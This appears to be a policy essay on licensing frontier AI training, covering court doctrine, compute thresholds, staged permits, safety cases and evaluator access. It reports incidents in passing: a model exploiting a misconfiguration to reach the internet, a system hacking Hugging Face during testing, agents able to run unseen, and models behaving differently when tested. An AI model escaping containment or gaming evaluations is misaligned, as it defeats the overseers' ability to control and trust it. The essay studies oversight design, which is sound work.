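American law requires a standard, but it can be as loose as the "reasonable assurance" the NRC needs before it licenses a reactor. The standard should also concern risk, but it need not measure the risk of each product, just as a state can license drivers without forecasting their journeys.

A licence granted before training need not be arbitrary, because a model's capabilities are not the only source of risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe dangers that come from how a company behaves. A foreign government might steal a badly guarded algorithm and build powerful models with it. An employee the company failed to vet might sabotage its safety systems. The company might also quietly abolish the internal procedures meant to prevent theft and sabotage. A regulator can set rules about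 all of these before training starts.

| Condition for starting a run | How an inspector could check it | Capability forecast needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training systems have no live internet connection | Test the network | None |
| The company vets and monitors staff who can reach the weights | Examine its records | None |
| The company can stop the run at once | Watch it do so | None |
| Containment would hold a model that attacked it | Attack it with experts and the best existing models | A rough upper limit on hacking skill |
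| The finished model will be unable to break into a company's network | Impossible before training | A precise one |

Even people who dislike regulation tend to accept the simpler conditions. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is cautious about new rules but finds those on training security the least controversial. He reports that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards, which now include cutting off live internet access, adding several layers of isolation and using its strongest models to test the defences.

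Security rules don't entirely remove the need for a forecast, because a new model may be better at breaking out than any model that tested the defences. But the regulator needs only an upper limit on that ability, which is easier to estimate than its precise level.

Developers can forecast some familiar skills to within a few percentage points, so the claim that nobody can know a model's capabilities beforehand is also too strong. However, Lourie, Hu and Cho found predictable improvement on only 39 percent of the tasks they examined. Uncertainty makes a decision arbitrary only if the decision depends on which forecast the regulator happens to believe.

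Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 1 to 50 percent chance that a planned model will be a dangerous hacker, and will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that a dangerous model escapes. If containment fails against such a model 1 time in 100, the chance of an escape is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200. The limit falls inside that range, so the regulator would have to choose a forecast to decide whether to approve the run. If containment fails only 1 time in 1,000, the chance is at most 1 in 2,000, and the regulator can approve the run without choosing a forecast. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how often containment would fail against a model that doesn't exist yet.

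### What a court would ask

Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, courts must set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". Judges consider whether the agency had adequate reasons for its decision, not whether they would have made the same one.

The leading case is about car safety. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with 1982 models. Carmakers planned to put automatic belts in nearly all their cars, and most of these belts would be easy to detach. In 1981, under a new president, the department's road-safety agency dropped the requirement because it doubted that the belts would save many lives.

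In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency's decision was arbitrary because it had not considered simply requiring airbags and had given too little thought to the difference between a belt that people must fasten on every trip and one that stays in use until someone detaches it. The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) summarises the test. An agency must examine the relevant data, rationally connect the facts to its decision, and explain itself satisfactorily.

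The justices accepted that agencies often have to act before the evidence settles a question, but held that an agency can't justify a decision merely by reciting "substantial uncertainty". A department could therefore lose in court if it refused a training run only because nobody knew what the model would do. It could also lose if it never considered allowing the run under tighter security, just as the road-safety agency never considered requiring airbags.

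Earlier the same month, the U.S. Supreme Court had accepted a very uncertain prediction by the NRC. The agency needed a general estimate of the environmental effects of reactor waste to use when licensing individual plants. No permanent repository existed, but NRC staff believed engineers would develop one, so the agency assumed that buried waste would release nothing. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged this "zero release" assumption and won in the appeals court.

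The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*. Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* reports that the justices relied on the NRC's cautious estimates of the risks and its openness about the scientific uncertainty. They wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science" within its own expertise. The United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from power reactors, so a court can accept a prediction decades before anyone finds out whether it was right.

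An AI department could not count on the same deference from courts. The law the NRC was applying required it to consider environmental effects, not to show that a repository would be safe, and a repository would need its own licence. The NRC and its predecessor also had decades of experience with reactors, while a new department would have almost none with AI. *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* (Adler, 2021) questions whether courts should defer so readily to an agency's science when constitutional rights are involved, as they may be with AI.

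### What Loper Bright changed

Since 2024, agencies have had less freedom to decide what the law allows them to do. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what the law means.

Bolinder (2026) explains how this fits with *State Farm*. A court must first identify the power that Congress gave the agency, work out its limits and check that the agency stayed within them. It then asks whether the decision was arbitrary, but it may not strike down a decision merely because it seems unwise. *Loper Bright* therefore leaves *Baltimore Gas* largely intact. The Supreme Court made the same distinction between interpreting a law and reviewing an agency's use of discretion in a 2025 case about a planned railway in Utah.

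The Fermi ruling would be less secure today, because the majority gave weight to the Atomic Energy Commission's reading of the Atomic Energy Act. Congress could avoid that problem by stating in the law what a regulator must find before training and what it may leave until later. Congress can still grant the regulator discretion explicitly, with words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate".

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) apply these doctrines to AI licensing. They favour restricting dangerous models, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate the legal obstacles. They conclude that no existing agency has the authority to license frontier models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology sets standards but can't enforce them. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his reporting rules, is meant to secure supplies for national defence rather than to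 restrict them.

Courts also want clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency had no such permission to shift electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher have no doubt that judges would treat AI licensing the same way, since private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024. Congress would have to make clear that it meant to authorise licensing, but it would not have to list every measure.

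The Sanders-Casar bill would create that authority, but companies could still challenge the new department's power to define "advanced" AI. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide such choices. Courts have usually applied this test leniently, but the sponsors could reduce the legal risk by stating what the definition should be based on, such as a model's ability to do particular kinds of harm.

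### Speed and the developer's rights

Even with clear authority, an agency may be too slow to keep its standards current. Mark and Scher describe the usual steps for an important new rule. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a draft. The public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 for a complex rule. The White House can then take another 90 days to review the final text. With 60 days for comments, these steps can take 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR reported in November 2026, they would grow more than fourfold in 240 days.

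An agency also needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more companies. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, but that figure leaves out the budget office's final 60-day review. All the steps they list, including that review, add up to 268 days.

They want Congress to exempt AI licensing from these reviews and from public comment. Agencies can already skip public comment when they have "good cause", and a federal appeals court accepted that justification for 2003 rules barring people who posed a security risk from holding pilots' licences. But a district court blocked the Covid-19 mask rule for public transport partly because it rejected the agency's claim of good cause.

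Dropping public comment would save time but make bad rules more likely, since outside experts often notice what officials have missed. It might be better to keep the rule general and put the technical details in each company's licence. The agency could then update a licence without rewriting the rule for everyone, though it would still have to explain why it treated companies differently.

The Constitution also protects companies from losing property without a fair procedure. Under that rule, refusing a licence before training is easier to defend than withdrawing one later, because a company must have a legitimate claim to something before it can object to losing it. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to recognise such a claim to a model that doesn't exist yet. They still expect lawsuits, because a company may have spent heavily on preparation. They recommend that the law state when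 a company's entitlement begins and that licences expire unless renewed.

Once a company has a licence, the government may have to give it a hearing before taking the licence away. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver was likely to be liable. In an emergency, the government can act before a hearing. In 1908 the Court let Chicago, without a prior hearing, seize food that the city judged unfit to eat, and Mark and Scher expect judges to allow similar speed against an imminently dangerous model.

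The First Amendment could cause a regulator more trouble. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, although the Supreme Court has not ruled on either. As a precaution, they recommend clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts and a duty on the government to justify any refusal. This last duty would reverse the burden of proof in nuclear licensing, where the applicant has to show a reactor is safe. If nobody could predict what a model would do, the uncertainty would then count against the regulator instead of the company.

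Mark and Scher also expect licensing to require developers to make a safety case for release before development begins. No developer could honestly make that case if it depended on the finished model lacking a dangerous skill. A safety case for the training run would be more realistic, because it could rely on security and containment.

### Compute as a proxy for risk

A rule can satisfy a court and still cover the wrong models. Most of the bills use training compute to decide which models to cover, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research shows that models become especially dangerous at 10^26 operations. Supporters of California's SB 1047 mostly defended that threshold as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

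Ball and Ramakrishnan do not object to proxies as such, since laws use them all the time. An American airline pilot, for example, normally needs 1,500 hours of flying experience, although no pilot suddenly becomes safe at that point. The pilot must also pass tests, so the hours mainly determine who may apply. A compute threshold can similarly determine which companies must apply for a licence without deciding who gets one. If it covers a harmless project by mistake, the company then has to do some paperwork. Using compute to decide whether a training run may go ahead would be much harder to defend.

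Compute has become less reliable even as a way to decide who must apply for a licence. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used too little compute for SB 1047 to cover it. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* had already warned that licensing only the most capable systems would not be enough.

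A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. If the gains that Patel and Han measured from better data and recipes multiply together and continue at the same rate, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 2 × 10^24 after six years to capture equally capable models. Lowering it would bring in more companies as computing gets cheaper, which could strain a small agency's resources.

Another problem is deciding which computation to count. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total exceeds 10^26 only if the law counts both. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should also include failed attempts, or the computation used to generate artificial training data. They also ask whether the law should cover a smaller model if its more efficient design came from a covered model. Legislators can answer these questions, but companies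 would have reason to exploit any definition.

Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, see a similar difficulty with copying the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. This kind of regulation requires experiments and a government decision based on the results. They argue that it works less well when the product is hard to define and its harms are deeply uncertain.

### Regulating developers instead of models

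Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the law to large developers rather than particular models. In their example, it would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that only five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

The proposal compares regulating AI developers as organisations to finance, where regulators supervise banks this way because products change quickly and a failure inside the bank can make a safe product risky overnight. The comparison suits AI companies because they keep modifying their models after release. Developers covered by the rules might have to report new capabilities and dangerous behaviour at regular intervals, so nobody would need to decide whether an update counts as a new model. The proposal leaves open how strict the rules should be, and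 they could range from disclosure requirements to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants.

Spending is also a proxy, and quite a loose one, though it probably changes more slowly than the compute a dangerous model needs. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on 2023 hardware. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, this costs $140 million, so a company could complete several such runs in a year without spending $1 billion. Adding a compute threshold would close that gap, and Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such combinations.

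A company might also split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. They admit that they have no very good answer for what to do if dangerous capabilities spread to much smaller developers.

Licensing only the company may not be enough when a company with a good record plans an unusually risky run. The regulator would need some power to review individual runs, which would require at least a rough forecast.

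### Favouritism and capture

Uncertainty can also hide favouritism. If nobody can check the forecasts, a biased decision to approve one company's training run and refuse another's may look like honest judgement. The Atomic Energy Commission's enthusiasm for breeder reactors shows that officials don't need to be corrupt to lean towards approval.

A company can sue if a regulator treats it worse than similar companies without a rational basis, though Mark and Scher think such claims would rarely succeed. They recommend keeping evidence of each violation in case one developer is refused more often than others. Judges do allow politics some influence on regulation. In a partial dissent in *State Farm*, joined by three other justices, Justice William Rehnquist argued that a change of administration is a reasonable basis for an agency to reconsider the costs and benefits of its rules (Pierce, 2026).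 A vague licensing standard would therefore leave each new president considerable room to change who gets a licence.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, worried more about companies influencing the regulator. In June 2023 they argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology) that the industry's lobbying for licences could be regulatory capture. They warned that a few licensed firms would control the best models and could dismiss critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology. If thousands of products relied on the same model, one security flaw could affect them all.

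They also argued that governments could not enforce a licence, because malicious developers would ignore it and monitoring data centres would become more intrusive as training got cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition program to a given standard fell 44-fold. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, could be trained for less than $1 million. Their figures of 384 chips for 60 days, at $1.44 to $4.10 per chip per hour, give $0.8 million to $2.3 million, though large buyers usually pay less.

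Falcon is weak evidence about the frontier, because training it took roughly a hundredth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Hiding 29,000 chips for 100 days would be much harder than hiding 384 for 60. The objections about competition and enforcement conflict, since a licence that nobody can enforce would do little to protect the largest companies. Both could still be partly true if a licence stopped law-abiding start-ups but not criminals or foreign governments. A high threshold would reduce that problem by exempting most start-ups.

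Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that licensing might gain a few years at most. That time could be valuable if people used it to fix vulnerable software, as Anthropic intended when it restricted access to Mythos Preview. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) nonetheless put little weight on keeping models scarce. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look beyond aligning models and preventing their spread, and favour reforming institutions and making society more resilient. Their argument is a good reason not to rely on a licence alone, but it does not show that a licence would be arbitrary.

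*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) also raises the concern that licensing would entrench established companies. It adds that it is hard to set standards for a model without knowing how people will use it, and warns against regulating models when the danger lies elsewhere. In 2023, MIT researchers reported that chatbots had helped students find out how to start a pandemic, but Guha and colleagues found much the same information on Wikipedia. Controls on laboratories and suppliers of biological materials might therefore do more good. The comparison with Wikipedia is dated, and it would not apply to hacking, where Mythos Preview was a clear advance on earlier models.

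Some proposals would make companies evaluate internal models before using them to build their successors. Lorica asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. He doubts that a company's own assessment would be sufficient, but expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough experts. Private testers could help, though he points out that before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high grades to bad mortgage securities while taking fees from the banks that sold them. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards.

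The Stanford HAI policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) recommends incident reports and outside audits with government oversight. These would let officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without first building a large agency. They would also give a regulator better evidence than its own opinion when a company next applied to train a model. But incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, and auditors can't test a model that hasn't been trained yet.

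## Permission in stages, with conditions

A regulator can permit the early work on the evidence it has before training starts, then decide about each later step once there is a model to test. The NRC does something like this when it lets a company build a reactor with safety questions still open, and so does the FAA when it lets a manufacturer fly a prototype away from cities. Several proposals for AI take a similar approach. None of them works out every stage in full, but they fit together.

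### From the data centre to release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, argued that a licence covering only release could come too late. Thieves might steal a model before its release. Companies also try models out on staff and contractors, and may keep some unreleased and use them to develop other products. The 24 authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, thought licensing suited only the riskiest AI and might have been excessive for the models of 2023.

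A staged licence would begin with the company and the place where it trains its models. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a developer should have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new run. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) proposes licensing the data centre separately, so that Microsoft, for example, would need approval for the buildings where OpenAI trained. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes tightening security requirements as models improve, using a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. In 2024 no company met level three, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Belfield would enforce the rules partly by denying large numbers of advanced chips to companies that broke them.

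The developer would then apply for a permit to train up to a stated amount of compute. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) gives the most detailed design, adapting the FAA's process for a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. The process would cover any training run planned to exceed 10^26 operations. The applicant would describe the model's design and data, the compute for each part of training, the data centres and the safety measures. It would also forecast the model's scores at several checkpoints during training, with a tolerance range for each. The agency could accept wide ranges for an unusual model, but the safety measures would have to work even if the model were somewhat more capable than the developer expected.

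At each checkpoint, the developer would test the partly trained model after fine-tuning it to bring out its skills. If a score fell outside the tolerance range, the developer would have to revise its later forecasts. If those forecasts rose sharply, the agency would demand tighter security. It could also stop the run, for instance if the model already matched the world's best a third of the way through training and was still improving quickly. Salvador expects this to encourage honest forecasts, because predicting too much capability would mean paying for unnecessary security, while predicting too little would risk a pause.

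In Salvador's design, training continues unless the results are worrying. A strict hold point would stop the run until the regulator had reviewed the results. At $2 per chip per hour, leaving 29,000 chips idle costs about $1.4 million a day, so a two-week stop would add roughly $20 million to a run costing $140 million, unless the developer used the chips for something else in the meantime. Testing partly finished models is practical at least some of the time. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers early checkpoints of its reasoning model o3 as well as the versions it was considering for launch.

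The proposals cover internal use in less detail. Salvador treats access limited to trusted employees as a category of deployment with its own requirements, and lists secret internal use among the main ways a company might evade the system. A separate permission for internal use makes sense because employees may give a model access to valuable code and computers long before the public can use it.

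Salvador proposes that the agency and the developer agree on the requirements for release, and a test for each, while the model is training. This would save time because training takes months. A model that met every requirement would receive a "deployment card" stating who could use it and under what safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell explain why compulsory tests work better when the regulator can also refuse approval, and vice versa. A company has more reason to test thoroughly and follow the regulator's testing rules when the results decide whether it can sell the product.

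The developer's duties would continue after release. Smith would require it to keep testing the model and to monitor what users asked for and received. Anderljung and colleagues would have it repeat the risk assessment whenever someone discovered an important new capability, and the regulator could revoke the licence. But regulators have often struggled to enforce duties that begin after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI regulator should therefore be wary of approving a model on the promise of later research.

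### The developer's written argument

A company needs more than test results to explain why a model is safe enough for the next stage. Regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways use safety cases, which companies must provide, to decide whether to grant a licence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The company states what level of safety it must reach, gives its argument and evidence that it has reached it, and specifies the conditions under which the argument holds. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise.

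Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a chatbot open to the public. The developer has to show that the chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000 people or more is below one in 10 million a year. Nobody could demonstrate this from experience, as with the FAA's limit on catastrophic failures, so the developer argues instead that the model is unable to do serious harm. Experts define the skills it would need, and tests show that it lacks them. The developer leaves a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. If improvements used up the margin, the developer would have to write a new case.

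A developer can't use that argument once a model has the dangerous skill, as Mythos Preview did with hacking. The developer then has to show that its safeguards work, or that the model won't use the skill to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of such systems.

Safety cases suit a staged licence because the developer can revise the argument as the evidence changes. Before training, the developer would argue that its containment could hold any model the run might plausibly produce. Before release, it could argue from tests of the actual model. Fixed rules would be easier to enforce consistently and easier for outsiders to check, but officials would have to know in advance which precautions were adequate. Safety cases depend more on reviewers' judgement, which leaves more room for favouritism. There is little hard evidence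 that they prevent accidents in other industries, though most practitioners think they work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that safety cases for AI have departed considerably from established safety-case practice.

Outside experts have begun to review something similar. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Its reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, read a draft of the company's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The update covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to its public report. A regulator could review a safety case in much the same way, but would also decide whether the company could proceed.

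### A worked decision

A calculation with invented numbers shows when staging is worthwhile. Suppose a planned model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Releasing it is worth 100 if it is safe and minus 1,000 if it is dangerous. Training it costs 10. The regulator has a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones.

If the regulator approves training and release together, the expected value is

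0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 10 = −20

Refusing is worth 0. If the regulator permits training but allows release only when the model passes the test, there are four possible results:

| Result | Probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, passes and goes on sale | 0.81 | 100 | 81 |
| Safe, but wrongly fails | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous, and fails | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous, but passes and goes on sale | 0.02 | −1,000 | −20 |
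| Cost of training | | | −10 |
| **Total** | | | **51** |

Staging turns a project that the regulator should refuse into one worth 51. Spending 10 on training lets the regulator find out, imperfectly, what kind of model it is dealing with. Each assumption can get considerably worse before refusal becomes the better choice, if the others stay the same:

| Assumption | Starting value | Staging beats refusal if it is |
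|---|---|---|
| Harm a dangerous model does before the release decision | 0 | Below 510 |
| Share of dangerous models the test catches | 80% | Above 29% |
| Share of safe models the test wrongly fails | 10% | Below 67% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 10% | Below about 28% |
| Harm if a dangerous model goes on sale | 1,000 | Below 3,550 |
| Share of failed models the regulator releases anyway | 0% | Below 72% |

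Several smaller weaknesses can together have the same effect. For example, if the test catches half of dangerous models and each dangerous model causes 250 units of harm before the decision, staging is worth −4.

The regulator still needs to forecast the chance that a model is dangerous, but a rough estimate is enough. With this test, staging is the best of the three choices if that chance is between about 1 and 28 percent. Below that range, the test blocks too many safe models to be worth using, and above it, too many dangerous models pass.

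The size of a possible disaster matters more. If a dangerous model on general sale did 10,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, staging would be worth −129. The test would have to catch about 93 percent of dangerous models for staging to be better than refusal. People who fear a catastrophe far larger than any benefit can therefore accept the calculation and still want to prohibit the run.

A staged licence depends on limiting the harm a model can do before each decision, on tests that detect danger, and on a regulator that can refuse permission. If there are several hold points, the gap between them must be shorter than the range over which developers can forecast reliably. Otherwise the model may become too capable for its containment before anyone tests it again.

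### Harm before the decision

The OpenAI system that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a safety test, before release. Hold points would require more such tests, so the tests need containment. Ordinary work inside a company can be risky too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the study's conclusion that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without humans knowing.

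Theft could make the release decision irrelevant, because the thief wouldn't need the regulator's permission. In a framework for legislators, Anthropic (2026) warns that a model that is safe to release isn't safe if someone can steal it. Outside testing also gives attackers more possible ways in. Anthropic resumed outside tests of its Claude models' hacking ability after incidents involving the models, with new safety controls and security requirements for the testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

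Defenders of staging can reply that a licence covering only release would leave all these dangers in place, while a training permit at least lets the regulator demand better containment. This is a good answer to people who prefer less regulation, but not to those who would refuse the run, since a model can't escape if nobody trains it. Defenders still have to show those critics that the expected harm before each decision is small. The incidents companies have disclosed so far were nowhere near catastrophic, but they are little evidence of how well containment would work for more capable models.

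### What a test can miss

Nobody knows what share of dangerous models the current tests would catch. To measure it, testers would need models known to be dangerous, few of which exist. A regulator could have developers train small models with a hidden skill and see how many the testers found, but the result might not apply to a frontier model.

Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, which would make the scores misleading. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently, so good behaviour during testing is weaker evidence than it looks.

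Deep access to a model does not guarantee a clear result. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It had access to the final model, the model's unedited reasoning, and a "railfree" version that apparently had its safeguards removed. But its measurement of the model's time horizon still depended heavily on how staff detected and treated certain results. A regulator that based a permit on that measurement would have had to defend those choices.

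Adding tests helps only if they miss different dangerous models. Suppose the regulator in the worked example adds a second test with the same error rates, and a model must pass both. If the errors are independent, only 4 percent of dangerous models pass both, and the value of staging rises from 51 to about 59. If the two tests miss the same dangerous models but wrongly fail different safe ones, the value drops to about 43.

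Defenders can point out that tests don't have to be excellent. In the example, catching 30 percent of dangerous models would be just enough. Tests are also better evidence that a model has a skill than that it lacks one. Mythos Preview's 181 working attacks on Firefox left no reasonable doubt that it could hack. A regulator can therefore be more confident when it stops a model because of a test result than when it clears one.

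Testing methods are also improving. OpenAI has tried replaying earlier conversations, with privacy protections, to see how a new model would respond in realistic use. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) reports that this improved OpenAI's risk estimates and made models less likely to realise they were being tested. The method is probably better at finding common misbehaviour than preventing a rare catastrophe, because few ordinary conversations involve an attempt to cause one.

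### How far apart to put the hold points

Published experiments suggest roughly how long the gaps between tests could be. Apple's researchers forecast familiar skills well for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute as their trial models. Snell and colleagues could predict the appearance of some skills from models with a quarter of the necessary compute. Suppose a regulator trusts forecasts over a fourfold increase. In a 100-day run at constant speed, the hold points would fall on about day 6 and day 25, and the final test would come on day 100. The last gap would be 75 days, because each fourfold increase takes four times as long as the one before. Requiring a test at every doubling would add tests on about day 12 and day 50, which seems a small burden for cutting the longest gap from 75 days to 50.

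If training continued during the tests, the gaps would be longer than they looked. If the results from day 25 took two weeks to arrive, the model would by then have been trained with 56 percent more compute than the version tested. The regulator would have to count that time as part of the gap or stop the run until the results arrived.

Those forecasts were for pretraining with the same data and methods throughout. Reinforcement learning can add a lot of skill with relatively little compute, so hold points based on compute alone could miss the most important part of training. Belfield acknowledges that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if compute stopped driving progress. A permit could cover reinforcement learning by requiring a test before it began and another whenever scores on related tasks rose by a set amount. The difference in hacking ability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos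 Preview shows why the tests should cover dangerous skills directly, even when the developer is training the model for something else.

Salvador recognises that scaling laws may not predict new capabilities. But comparing forecasts with results at each checkpoint would show how predictable a particular run was. If a developer's forecasts had failed at the last two checkpoints, the regulator could set the next one sooner. These comparisons would also provide better evidence than now exists on whether developers can forecast dangerous skills, because developers would have to make their forecasts before seeing the results.

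### Whether the regulator can refuse

The two leading AI companies disagree about how much power the regulator should have. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a government evaluation of the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would evaluate the models but could not block their release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the requirement would therefore be weakest when the evaluators were busiest.

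In the worked example, releasing an untested model is worth −20, the same as approving it outright. If a fifth of models were released this way, the average value of the system would fall from 51 to about 37. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of approving models automatically when the deadline passes. She estimates from a draft House bill that the agency might get about $100 million a year. Testing a model costs fairly little compared with training one, but CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for scarce experts and build secure facilities for classified work.

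OpenAI's approach has some advantages. A slow or politically biased agency could not block a useful model, and companies could keep releasing frequent small improvements. Companies would also have to publish the evaluation's findings and their response. Khan considers this approach workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophes, since neither publicity nor a later lawsuit would undo one.

Anthropic's framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, describes ways for an agency to block further models from a company that had broken the rules and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. A company would break the rules by releasing a model that it or an independent evaluator had found to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. To prevent the agency from abusing these powers, Anthropic suggests that it could be required to go to court, or to act only on a fixed list of violations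 and not on its own assessment of risk. With a fixed list, the evaluators' independence would be crucial, because a lenient evaluator could leave the agency with no grounds to act. Anthropic proposes rating evaluators and assigning the best ones to companies at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Neither company's proposal would require permission to train.

Companies have meanwhile let some outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and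 publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. This gives the assessors more freedom than METR had in June, when OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Embedded assessors could make hold points much quicker, because they would already know the systems and could watch a run as it happened. But they are there by agreement with the companies and have no legal power to stop a run. Bank examiners have legal authority, and there are far more of them. Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. A licensing law could make the assessors' access a condition of the permit, so that a company that withdrew it would lose its right to train.

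The regulator would face the most pressure at release. Belfield expected frontier runs to cost billions of dollars and later tens of billions, which makes the old objection to the Fermi permit more serious. In the worked example, a model that fails the test has a 47 percent chance of being dangerous, and releasing it would be worth about −418. The cost of training shouldn't affect the decision, because refusing the release won't bring the money back. But if the company would receive all the benefit and expected to pay for less than about 11 percent of any damage, it would profit on average from releasing even a model that had failed, which gives it another reason to press for approval.

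Early hold points reduce this pressure, since a company that has to stop a quarter of the way through has used about a quarter of the run's planned computation. The regulator also has options between full release and none. It can ask for more tests or safeguards, as Belfield suggests, or limit access to selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies have reason to behave well because they will need the same regulator's approval for their next product. AI developers release models often enough for this incentive to work on them too, but it would have little effect on a company that expected its next model to decide the race, or that would go bankrupt without that model.
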